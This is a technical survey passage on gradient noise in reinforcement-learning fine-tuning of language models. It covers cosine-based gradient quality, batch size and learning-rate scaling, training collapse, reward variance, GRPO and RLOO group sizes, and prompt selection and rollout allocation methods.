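Noise turns an update away from the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. A single update to a language model may be nearly perpendicular to that direction, and training can still work because the noise in successive updates partly cancels out. Less noise does not guarantee faster learning, though. Even with an exact gradient, a policy learns slowly when all its likely responses earn nearly the same reward.

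### Length and direction

Let $g$ be the true policy gradient and $\hat g$ an estimate of it. The mean squared error, $\mathbb{E}\|\hat g - g\|^2$, combines errors in length and direction. Both matter under plain gradient ascent, where an estimate twice as long as $g$ doubles the step. The Adam optimiser divides each parameter's average gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size, so doubling every gradient would leave its steps unchanged. With Adam, the learning rate therefore sets the length of the step, and the estimate mostly determines its direction.

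Wei and colleagues judge an estimate $\hat g$ by its cosine with the true gradient $g$, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. A small step of fixed length $\eta$ along $\hat g$ raises expected reward by about $\eta\,\|g\|\cos(\hat g, g)$, so a cosine of 0.5 gives about half the improvement of an exact gradient. Squared error can mislead here because subtracting a group mean shortens the expected gradient without changing its direction, and squared error includes that shortening as bias.

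Adam rescales each parameter separately, which also changes the direction of the step. The cosine therefore measures how well an estimator recovers the gradient, but it is only a rough guide to how much an Adam step will help.

Errors in length also matter inside a batch, because scaling some prompts' gradients more than others changes the direction of their sum. GRPO does this when it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. With rewards of 0 or 1, the division still preserves the expected direction for each prompt, but *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample for other rewards.

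### The cosine formula

An estimator's mean, $\bar g$, may differ from $g$. Call the cosine between them the alignment, $c$. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a one-rollout estimate divided by $\|\bar g\|^2$. Averaging $N$ independent rollouts divides the variance by $N$, so the average squared length of the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g_N\|^2 = \|\bar g\|^2\left(1 + \frac{\nu}{N}\right).$$

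The noise averages zero, so the part of $\hat g_N$ that lies along $g$ has an average length of $c\,\|\bar g\|$. The cosine is this part divided by the length of the whole estimate. Wei and colleagues replace that length with the square root of its mean square, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat g_N, g)] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/N}}.$$

The approximation is good when the squared length of the estimate varies little from batch to batch. For an estimator with $c = 1$ and a noise scale of 3,000, it gives:

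| Rollouts | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 9,000 | 0.87 |
| 30,000 | 0.95 |

Quadrupling the number of rollouts doubles the cosine while $N$ is far below the noise scale, but extra rollouts add little once $N$ is far above it. More rollouts do not remove bias, so the cosine never rises above $c$. An estimator with an alignment of $c = 0.8$ and a noise scale of 1,000 would reach a cosine of 0.57 with 1,000 rollouts, better than the 0.50 in the table, but only 0.76 with 9,000.

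Responses that share a group baseline are not independent, so Wei and colleagues treat each group as one unit and multiply the variance of its average gradient by $G$. The same formula then applies, with a noise scale that depends on the group size.

### Longer responses are noisier

Wei and colleagues also derive a limit on how fast the noise scale grows with the length of an episode. Take the REINFORCE estimate $r\psi$, with a reward between 0 and 1 and a response of $T$ tokens. The vector $\psi$ is the sum of the tokens' gradients. Given the text so far, each token's gradient averages zero, so the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated and their mean squared lengths simply add. If each is at most $C$, then $\mathbb{E}\|r\psi\|^2 \le CT$, and therefore

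$$\nu \le \frac{CT}{\|g\|^2} - 1.$$

Making responses ten times longer raises this limit on the noise scale about tenfold, provided the true gradient's norm does not shrink. If the actual noise scale grew as fast as the limit, the developer would need ten times as many rollouts to keep the same cosine between the estimated and true gradients. This assumes a single reward at the end of the response. When rewards accumulate at every step, the standard bound on the variance grows faster, as $T^3$.

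They tested this on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, where it controls a jointed runner. As episodes grew from 5 to 25 to 200 actions, the noise scale of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation rose from 13 to 447 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 1,949 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. The growth was uneven partly because the true gradient also changed length. In HalfCheetah, the variance of the REINFORCE estimate grew almost in proportion to $T$, as the bound predicted, but it was only about 2% of the bound.

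The cosine formula was more accurate. Wei and colleagues estimated $c$ and $\nu$ from batches of 65,536 episodes and predicted the cosine for batches as small as 16. They approximated the true gradient using about two million episodes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. However, the policies were tiny, and the one for HalfCheetah had only 5,772 parameters.

### How good are gradients in practice?

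Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues first measured the problem in simulated robots, in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018). They trained policies with PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO. They approximated the true gradient with ten million actions and compared it with estimates from about 2,000 actions, the usual number at the time. The estimates correlated poorly with the true gradient, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. The correlation was worse on harder tasks and later in training, but the policies still improved.

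In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked for the true gradient of the language model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B during GRPO training with a verifier. If a gradient estimate were pure noise, averaging over ten times as many responses would cut its squared length by a factor of ten. From sets of four responses to whole batches, the squared length fell to within 4% of the pure-noise prediction. The true gradient was too small to detect, so they could give only a lower limit of about 60,000 responses for the noise scale at every checkpoint after the first few steps.

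Their optimiser steps used 64 or 512 responses. With a noise scale of 60,000, the formula gives a cosine with the true gradient of at most 0.03 for the smaller step and 0.09 for the larger. Training can still make progress because the useful parts of successive steps add up, while the noise grows only as the square root of the number of steps. If the true gradient had kept the same direction over a full run of 98,304 responses, its cosine with the total movement could have reached 0.79. The direction changes during a real run, so the actual figure is probably lower.

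Other measurements on language models are narrower. As described earlier, Zhou and colleagues measured squared error on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but squared error does not separate error in the gradient's length from error in its direction. Wei and colleagues measured cosines using compressed gradients of Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, mainly to check their choice of 16 responses per prompt.

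Less accurate gradients sometimes accompany better learning. In *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots with PPO and varied what the policy's output controlled: the torque at each joint, its target velocity or its target position. On Reacher, an arm-control task, the versions that learned best had the least accurate gradients. The same was true on a walking task for the first 700,000 steps, after which the pattern reversed.

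Part of the explanation may be that gradients are harder to estimate when a policy performs well. Near an optimum the true gradient is small, so the same amount of noise changes the estimate's direction more. But when Schneider and colleagues used 100,000 samples for each gradient instead of 64, performance did not always improve. They suggest that some noise can help a policy escape a poor local optimum. The objective may also be part of the cause. Ilyas and colleagues found that following PPO's clipped objective could lower the true reward even with several orders of magnitude more samples than usual.

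### The gap that noise leaves behind

The cosine describes one update. Zhou and colleagues derived a bound on the result of many. Let $\Delta_n$ be the gap after $n$ updates between the policy's expected reward and the best achievable. For plain gradient ascent with a constant learning rate $\eta$ and an unbiased estimate, up to a constant factor in its length, their bound can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_n] \le \big(1 - 2m\eta + Lm\eta^2\big)^n\, \mathbb{E}[\Delta_0] + \frac{L\,\eta\, M}{2m\,(2 - L\eta)}.$$

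$M$ is the largest mean squared error of the gradient estimate at any setting of the parameters. $L$ limits how quickly the true gradient can change, and $m$ sets a minimum steepness. The first term shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows during training, but the second does not depend on $n$. Near the optimum, the true gradient is too small to outweigh the noise, so the parameters keep moving around the best policy without settling on it.

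The hill $J(\theta) = J_{\max} - \theta^2/2$ has one parameter and $L = m = 1$. With $M = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each update removes 19% of the first term, and the lasting gap is 0.0053. The bound is exact on this hill if the noise is equally large everywhere. Halving the learning rate reduces the lasting gap to 0.0026, but each update then removes only 10% of the first term. Doubling the number of independent rollouts halves the gap without slowing the approach. Zhou and colleagues show that the gap falls towards zero if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. None of these remedies removes bias. If every gradient estimate on this hill were 0.1 too high, training would settle at $\theta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.005, at any learning rate.

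The proof needs several assumptions, and language models meet them unevenly:

- Rewards must be bounded, as verifier rewards are but reward-model scores often are not.
- The true gradient must change no faster than $L$ allows, and the gradient of a response's log-probability must be bounded, for every setting of the parameters. A neural network may satisfy this in the region that training covers, but nothing guarantees it everywhere.
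- The learning rate must be below $1/(2L)$, and nobody knows $L$ for a large model.
- The squared length of the true gradient must be at least $2m\Delta$ everywhere, which is called the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. It allows many equally good policies, but it rules out flat regions far from the best one.

The last condition fails even for the two-response policy used earlier. If that policy succeeds with probability $p$, its gradient is $p(1-p)$ and its gap is $1-p$, so the condition becomes $p^2(1-p) \ge 2m$. The left side is 0.125 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.0001 at $p = 0.01$. It approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so no positive $m$ works for every policy.

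The bound can also be too pessimistic because it uses the largest error anywhere, while the noise in a leave-one-out estimate disappears as $p$ approaches 1 and nearly all responses become the same. It also leaves out Adam, clipping and the KL penalty. So the bound is a good reason to expect noise to limit a run with a constant learning rate, but it cannot predict the size of the gap for a real model.

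### When the signal itself is weak

At $p = 0.01$ the difficulty is a flat objective, which would slow training even if the developer knew the gradient exactly. The gradient for one prompt is the average of $(r - V(x))\,\psi$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits its length:

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(r)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\psi\|^2}.$$

$\operatorname{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the reward over the policy's responses to the prompt, the within-prompt variance from earlier sections. This variance makes estimates of expected reward noisier, but training also depends on it, because a policy learns from the differences in reward between its responses.

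Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low reward variance at the start of training keeps learning slow for a long time. The time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average variance raised to the power $-1/3$, so reducing the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result applies to both the proxy reward used in training and the target reward. It holds because low variance keeps both the gradient and its rate of change small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

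A more accurate reward model can therefore train a policy less effectively. Accuracy here is the share of response pairs that the model ranks correctly, and it doesn't measure how far apart their scores are. Suppose a policy almost always gives either a good or a fair answer, each half the time, and almost never a bad one. One reward model scores the three answers 0.51, 0.50 and −1. It ranks them perfectly, but the reward variance is only 0.000025. A second model scores them 1, −1 and 0. It wrongly ranks the bad answer above the fair one, but the reward variance is 1 and the gradient towards the good answer is 200 times as long. The ranking error hardly matters at first, because the policy almost never gives the bad answer.

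Razin and colleagues study a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible response. They prove that for any starting policy of this kind, training with some perfectly accurate reward model improves the policy arbitrarily slowly, while training with a model that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly can improve it quickly. They also prove that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy, because a model may give clearly different rewards to responses that one policy often produces and another almost never does.

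These theorems assume plain gradient ascent in very small steps. Adam can scale up a gradient that is uniformly small, and so can GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Neither helps if the few informative responses are too rare to appear in the sample. A fixed KL penalty also outweighs small differences in reward more easily than large ones.

Razin and colleagues used sampled gradients to train Pythia-2.8B with RLOO. Their target reward was ArmoRM, an existing high-quality reward model, in place of human judgments. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set. They made another by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale. The table shows three of the five proxies, the squeezed model and ArmoRM itself.

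| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all data from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed target | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Target itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the target reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one proxy raised the target reward faster than training on the target itself. After one epoch, the gain in target reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful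 of reward models, one of them built to have low variance, so their exact sizes mean little.

The advantage of high variance was also temporary. With longer training on a proxy, the target reward levelled off sooner and could fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several policies, the best reward model depended on the starting policy. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the target reward did not rise to match.

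### Learning speed and collapse

A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient for each update but allows fewer updates for the same number of rollouts. Li and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Two Clocks* with batches of 512 to 8,192 responses. They split each batch into eight parts, took one Adam step on each part, and scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, a common rule.

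The cosine formula explains the rule's appeal. If a step uses $b$ responses and $b$ is far below the noise scale $\nu$, the step's cosine with the true gradient is about $\sqrt{b/\nu}$, so an Adam step of length $\eta$ moves about $\eta\sqrt{b/\nu}$ along that gradient. That is $\eta/\sqrt{b\nu}$ per response, which stays constant if $\eta$ grows as $\sqrt b$. Large and small batches should therefore move the policy equally far along the gradient for the same number of responses. But large batches take fewer, longer steps, and the gradient changes along the way. In Li and colleagues' model, the progress lost per response grows in proportion to the batch size and becomes serious above a critical batch size, which falls as the learning rate rises.

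Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems using GRPO and a verifier, with eight responses per prompt and usually 98,304 responses per run. They measured how many more responses training took to reach 15% accuracy on held-out problems with a batch size of 4,096 than with a batch size of 512.

| Learning rate for the 512 batch | Extra responses for the 4,096 batch | Estimated critical batch |
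|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 40% | 9,300 |
| 0.000005 | 72% | 4,000 |
| 0.00001 | 134% | 1,900 |

At the middle rate, a batch of 1,536 learned about as fast per response as one of 512. PPO's clipping did not cause the slowdown, since the larger batch still needed 23–43% more responses with one step per batch, where clipping has no effect. Li and colleagues did not measure the curvature that their explanation relies on, so the evidence for it is indirect.

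Collapse followed a different pattern. Without clipping, at the highest learning rate in the table, the run with a batch size of 4,096 collapsed after 56 to 80 optimiser steps and the run with a batch size of 512 after 648. Both collapsed after roughly 30,000 to 50,000 responses. Li and colleagues propose that a run collapses when its accumulated drift along the average gradient reaches a threshold. The number of responses before collapse should then be proportional to $1/\eta$ at a fixed batch size, whereas a random walk driven by noise would make it proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Across 21 runs without clipping, the fitted exponent was between 0.64 and 0.72, which is below both predictions but closer to the drift prediction of 1. If the drift explanation is right, averaging away more noise would not by itself prevent collapse.

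Individual runs varied widely. Of two unclipped runs with identical settings and a batch size of 4,096, one collapsed after about 30,000 responses and later recovered, while the other was still stable at 147,000. The main pattern did appear in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the number of batches before failure differed by a factor of six between the two batch sizes, but the number of responses differed by a factor of only 1.3.

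Clipping delayed collapse, especially for large batches. With a batch size of 512, training lasted about twice as long with the clip. With a batch size of 4,096, clipped training collapsed within the budget only after Li and colleagues doubled the learning rate, and it still lasted four times as long as without the clip. In the larger batch, the clip removed only about 0.5% of tokens, but the combined gradient of those tokens was more than half as long as the full gradient. Widening the clip sped up early learning, but accuracy later declined, and one of two runs collapsed.

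These results suggested starting with a small batch, while training with it is faster, and switching to a large one before training becomes unstable. Runs that switched from 512 responses per batch to 4,096 or 8,192 after about 25,000 total responses did nearly as well as runs with the best fixed batch size. Switching after 49,000 or 74,000 responses worked about as well, but switching after 12,000 lost part of the small batch's early advantage.

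## How many rollouts does one update need, and how should they be divided?

A developer who can generate $N$ rollouts for an update may divide them among many prompts with a few responses each, or fewer prompts with more responses each. The best number of responses per prompt depends on how much gradients vary between prompts. On common mathematics data sets, using about 8 to 64 responses per prompt gives nearly the same error. The learning rate, which has to change with $N$, often matters more. Concentrating on prompts that produce both right and wrong answers can reduce the number of rollouts needed, but it changes how much each prompt counts in training.

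### The best group size

The best group size follows from the formula, introduced earlier, that Gong and colleagues derived for the error of the leave-one-out gradient:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{c_1}{P} + \frac{c_2}{PG} + \frac{c_3}{PG(G-1)},$$

where

$$c_1 = \mathbb{E}\|\nabla V(x) - \nabla J\|^2, \qquad c_2 = \mathbb{E}\|(r - V(x))\,\psi - \nabla V(x)\|^2,$$
$$c_3 = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(r \mid x)\;\mathbb{E}[\|\psi\|^2 \mid x]\big] + \mathbb{E}\|\nabla V(x)\|^2.$$

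The three terms come from differences between prompts, noise in single responses and error in the estimated baseline.

Now fix the budget at $N = PG$ and multiply the error by $N$:

$$N \cdot \mathrm{MSE} = c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G-1}.$$

Larger groups leave fewer prompts, so the first term grows with $G$, while the last term shrinks because the baseline improves. The middle term depends only on the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives $c_1 = c_3/(G-1)^2$, and the best group size is

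$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

$N$ does not appear in this formula, so a developer whose budget doubles should double the number of prompts and keep the group size the same.

Suppose $c_1 = 1$ and $c_3 = 49$, so that $G^* = 8$. Without the constant $c_2$, $N$ times the error is 20.3 with groups of 4, 15 with groups of 8 and 19.3 with groups of 16. But $c_2$ is usually large. Gong and colleagues found it within about 10% of $c_3$ in five tasks. If $c_2$ is also 49, the three totals are 69.3, 64 and 68.3, so halving the best group size adds only about 8% to the error, and doubling it adds about 7%.

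Choosing $G$ instead of $G^*$ adds $c_1(G-G^*)^2/(G-1)$ to $N$ times the error. In the example, a group four rollouts too small adds 5.3 and one four too large adds 1.5, so it is safer to guess high.

Gong and colleagues measured the constants after 150 training steps, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The table applies the error formula to their measurements. The first three tasks are synthetic puzzles, and DAPO-Math-17k is a set of competition math problems.

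| Task | $c_3/c_1$ | Best group size | Extra error at $G=2$ | Extra error at $G=8$ | Extra error at $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7 | 3.6 | 20% | 20% | 420% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6.3 | 47% | 1% | 134% |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7.4 | 50% | 0.1% | 87% |
| GSM8K | 291 | 18 | 73% | 4% | 10% |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 507 | 24 | 78% | 6% | 4% |

These constants cover only the parameters in the last four of each model's 28 layers, and those for the full gradient may differ. The formula leaves out clipping, the KL penalty, Adam and GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

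### Group size in training

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with 1,024 rollouts per update and groups of 4 to 128, running each setting five times. Groups of 32 gave the highest accuracy at every checkpoint except the first, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. The formula predicts differences this small. With Gong and colleagues' constants for the same model and data set, the error with groups of 32 is only 2% above the minimum.

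They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B once at each setting on MATH. The best group size was 64 with 1,024 or 2,048 rollouts per update and 128 with 4,096. With 1,024 rollouts, accuracy was 76.8% for groups of 4, 74.9% for groups of 8 and 77.5% for groups of 16. An error curve with a single minimum could not make accuracy fall and then rise as groups grow, so much of the variation is probably noise. One run per setting is too few to tell whether the best group size stays the same as the number of rollouts per update grows.

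Because $c_3/c_1$ changes as the policy learns, Gong and colleagues re-estimate it during training from a small pilot sample. $c_1$ is hard to estimate because it is small. If the pilot has $g$ responses per prompt, the spread of the prompts' estimated gradients overstates $c_1$ by $c_2/g + c_3/(g(g-1))$. On GSM8K with $g = 8$, this makes the estimate about 46 times too large and would give groups of about 4 instead of 18. Subtracting the expected bias can leave an estimate of zero or less, and then the formula gives the largest group allowed. They therefore add a penalty for uncertainty in the estimated error, which rules out very large groups unless the pilot shows clearly that $c_1$ is small. This rule had a lower average error than either simpler rule at 27 of 30 pilot sizes.

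The adaptive method lengthened training by 7% to 10%. On GSM8K and the synthetic puzzles, it generally reached the highest accuracy, averaged over five runs. They also trained Qwen3-8B on the DAPO problems and tested it on ten mathematics benchmarks:

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 40.8% | 43.7% | 44.2% | 41.4% | 44.5% | 45.1% |

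The dip at 32 again looks like noise, and it is several times as large as the adaptive method's lead over groups of 64.

### The same total, divided differently

Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent found in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) that how they divided rollouts between prompts and responses hardly mattered. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with GRPO on a filtered version of the DAPO problems. Runs with 128 prompts and 8 responses per prompt learned about as fast as runs with 64 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. The same was true when they doubled the number of prompts in both.

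This result is compatible with a best group size of 24. With the table's constants for DAPO-Math-17k, groups of 8 have only 5% more error than groups of 16, which is too little to show up in a learning curve. The constants come from a different model, so the comparison is rough. Li and colleagues counted only the responses left after discarding groups in which every response had the same reward. Smaller groups are more likely to be discarded, so they can require generating more responses to retain the same number. Li and colleagues tested no groups smaller than 8, for which the formula predicts a larger increase in error.

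*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the baseline comes from something other than the group, one response to each of many prompts gives the least gradient variance. The error formula agrees, because such a baseline removes its third term. $N$ times the error is then $c_1G + c_2$, which is smallest at $G = 1$. So the only statistical reason to repeat a prompt within an update is to estimate its baseline.

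One experiment with OLMo-3-7B-Think kept the total number of rollouts fixed and varied the number of responses per prompt. Sampling eight responses per prompt gave a noisier gradient than sampling one, and the gap was larger when the prompts came from several domains instead of mathematics alone. However, the baselines in both conditions came from eight additional rollouts per prompt, which were generated beforehand and not counted in the total. The experiment therefore measures the value of varied prompts, but it does not show that sampling one response per prompt takes less compute overall.

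Mixing domains should increase $c_1$ and reduce the best group size. When Choi and colleagues trained two models on six kinds of task with the same compute, RLOO with two responses per prompt did about as well as DAPO with eight. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards groups with identical rewards and generates replacements. On Qwen3-4B, average scores over 17 benchmarks were 56.4% for RLOO and 56.8% for DAPO. On OLMo-3-7B, they were 48.3% and 48.0%. The formula gives groups of 2 and 8 the same error when $c_3/c_1$ is about 7, as in base conversion. A ratio near 7 is therefore a plausible explanation for the similar scores, but Choi and colleagues did not measure it, and the two algorithms differ in more than group size.

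### Batch size and learning rate

Whether a larger total slows learning per response depends on the learning rate. Li and colleagues scaled it with the square root of the batch size,

$$\eta(N) = \eta_0\sqrt{N/N_0},$$

where $\eta_0$ is a learning rate that works for a batch of $N_0$ responses. As explained earlier, this keeps the progress per response roughly constant when $N$ is far below the noise scale and training uses Adam.

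One experiment used a fixed group size of 8 and one optimiser step per batch, and measured how many retained responses the policy needed to reach about 77% on AIME problems from two years.

| Prompts per update | Learning rate (millionths) | Responses to target | Hours to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.71 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 1.41 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 2.00 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
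| 1,024 | 2.83 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 4.00 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 5.66 | 196,608 | 14.0 |
| 256, learning rate not scaled | 1.00 | 204,800 | 16.9 |

The learning curves stayed close together from 64 to 1,024 prompts per update (512 to 8,192 responses). Beyond that, the policy needed 60% more responses. The identical figures in the table are approximate because the policy was tested only at intervals. With PPO and one response per prompt, the rule held from 256 to 2,048 responses and failed at 4,096.

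When the batch was doubled from 128 to 256 prompts without raising the learning rate, the policy needed 67% more responses and 42% more time. A developer who tried only this comparison would wrongly conclude that the larger batch was bad.

With the scaled rate, larger batches saved time on the same hardware. Each step of text generation spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and one read serves every response in the batch. Doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts increased generation time by only 53%, although parameter update time roughly doubled.

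Li and colleagues define the *critical batch size* as the smallest batch that needs at most twice as many updates as the best batch of any size. A common model of the trade-off is

$$K(N) = K_{\min}\Big(1 + \frac{N_{\text{crit}}}{N}\Big),$$

where $K(N)$ is the number of updates needed to reach a target. The total number of responses is then $N K(N) = K_{\min}(N + N_{\text{crit}})$. At the critical size, training takes twice as many updates as with an enormous batch and twice as many responses as with a tiny one. Below it, the developer saves updates at little cost in responses. Above it, extra responses save few updates.

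Their runs do not show where this point is, because the number of updates still fell from 12 to 6 between the two largest batches, and even larger batches might have needed fewer. For a developer trying to save time, the useful limit was between 1,024 and 2,048 prompts, where the number of responses jumped.

In *Two Clocks*, discussed in the previous section, learning had already slowed at 4,096 responses per batch. One likely reason is the learning rate, which was at least one millionth for steps of 64 responses. Li and colleagues used one millionth for steps of 1,024 responses, which by the square-root rule is equivalent to a quarter of a millionth for steps of 64. The models also differed greatly in size, so a limit measured in one setup may not apply to another.

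### Groups with identical rewards

If a policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, all $G$ responses get the same 0/1 reward with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

In a group of eight responses, the probability that all succeed or all fail is 43% at a success rate of 0.1, but only 0.8% at 0.5. Such groups don't bias the update, but they add nothing to it, so the compute used to generate them is wasted. The problem arises mainly with verifiers, since a learned reward model rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score.

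Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, measured how often all responses in a group receive the same reward on DeepScaleR, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B failed all eight attempts on 34% of the prompts and passed all eight on 17%. During training on randomly drawn prompts, the share of groups with identical rewards was 62% with four responses, 48% with eight, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. The share falls slowly as groups grow because the policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds on most of these prompts. At a success rate of 0.01, all 32 responses are wrong 72% of the time.

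Developers can discard such groups, predict which prompts will produce them, or give promising prompts more rollouts. All three approaches use rewards to decide what enters the update, which could bias it. For 0/1 rewards and responses from the current policy, a rule that keeps or drops groups by their rewards alone can change how much a prompt counts relative to others, but not the direction of its expected update. This is because $\psi$ averages $\nabla V/p$ over right responses and $-\nabla V/(1-p)$ over wrong ones. A mixed group moves the policy towards its right responses and away from its wrong ones, so its expected update points along $\nabla V$ however many are right.

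### Discarding and choosing prompts

After generation, DAPO discards groups that would add only zeros to the update. As explained earlier, doing this with RLOO need not change the direction of the expected update, but it makes the update larger. If new random prompts replace half the groups, the expected update doubles in size. DAPO also divides by the standard deviation, which separately reweights prompts.

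A method that needs less compute is to sample eight answers to each prompt once, before training, and remove the prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. But a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 has a 43% chance of being removed, and it stays out even if the policy later gets better at it. Training then maximises the average reward over only the remaining prompts.

Koyluoglu's method predicts which prompts will give mixed rewards. It sorts prompts into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. For each bin, it estimates the standard deviation of rewards within a group and tracks the uncertainty of that estimate. To fill each place in a batch, it draws a random value from every bin's estimate, picks the bin with the highest value, and takes a random prompt from it. This procedure, called *Thompson sampling*, mostly picks bins with varied rewards but occasionally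 tries uncertain ones. After generation, the method updates its estimates with the new rewards.

The table compares the methods after 250 updates, with eight prompts and eight responses per update. Each accuracy is an average over two runs at that method's best learning rate. The model scored 37.5% before training.

| Method | Accuracy on held-out problems | Groups with identical rewards used in training | Rollouts generated per update |
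|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
| Filtering once before training | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
| DAPO | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

Thompson sampling did about as well as DAPO with less than half as many rollouts. This comparison favours Thompson sampling, however, because it uses a setting where the method had one of its largest leads over choosing prompts at random. Across the ten combinations of prompts per update and group size that Koyluoglu tried, the average lead was 0.64 points, and random choice did better in three of the four combinations with only four prompts per update.

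The best group size also depended on how the prompts were chosen. The best result with random prompts (41.6%) came from 4 prompts with 16 responses each, while the best with selected prompts (42.9%) came from 32 prompts with 4 responses each. Prompts with success rates near one half give mixed rewards even in small groups, so the budget can cover more prompts.

Across the ten combinations, the share of identical groups removed had a correlation of about zero with the gain in accuracy. The gain was larger when each batch covered a wider range of difficulties, with a correlation of 0.88. But when Koyluoglu widened the range at a fixed setting, accuracy rose much less than this correlation predicted, so the wider range may not be the cause.

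The learning rate also affected these comparisons. Thompson sampling led by an average of 0.26 points at a shared rate of 0.00001 and by 1.31 points at 0.00002. With groups of four and four random prompts, doubling the rate from 0.00001 to 0.00002 lowered accuracy from 41.0% to 36.9%, a larger change than any selection method produced.

Choosing which prompts to train on changes the objective. In the table's runs, Thompson sampling selected almost no prompts that the untrained model had never solved, although these were a third of the pool. Suppose a sampler chose only the middle third of prompts in the earlier three-type example. An update that raised their success rate by 0.06 and lowered the other two types' rates by 0.05 each would look like progress in training, but $J$ would fall by 0.013. Weighting each prompt by its original probability divided by its selection probability would correct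 for the selection, except for prompts the sampler never picks.

In Koyluoglu's tests, the changed objective did not lower accuracy on held-out problems from the original pool. The policy mainly became more consistent. On average over the ten combinations, it solved 15.1% of problems in all 16 attempts, compared with 14.2% for random prompts. It solved 75.0% at least once, compared with 75.5%, a difference within the noise.

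### Giving some prompts more rollouts

Instead of choosing which prompts to use, a developer can vary the number of responses per prompt. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, predict each prompt's success rate from recent results on similar prompts. They then divide the budget to minimise the total gradient variance, which for RLOO they take to be

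$$\sum_q \frac{a_q}{n_q - 1}, \qquad a_q \propto p_q(1-p_q),$$

where $n_q$ is the number of responses to prompt $q$. The solution makes $n_q - 1$ proportional to $\sqrt{p_q(1-p_q)}$, within upper and lower limits.

Their derivation replaces each gradient vector with its length, which ignores direction. The result still agrees with the exact error formula when $c_2 = c_3$, because $\frac{1}{G} + \frac{1}{G(G-1)} = \frac{1}{G-1}$. Gong and colleagues measured similar values for these two constants, so the rule is probably sound.

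For three prompts with success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and a budget of 24 responses, the method assigns about 6.7, 10.5 and 6.7 responses. The within-prompt variance is only 6% lower than if each prompt received eight. The reduction is larger when many prompts have success rates near 0 or 1.

Unequal group sizes can bias the update, depending on how the responses are averaged. If the software averages over all responses at once, the middle prompt counts 1.6 times as much as each of the others. Averaging within each prompt first, then across prompts, avoids this for RLOO. If the whole group's mean is subtracted instead, the middle prompt still gets 6% more weight, because this multiplies each prompt's expected gradient by $(n-1)/n$, where $n$ is the group size, and the middle prompt's group is larger.

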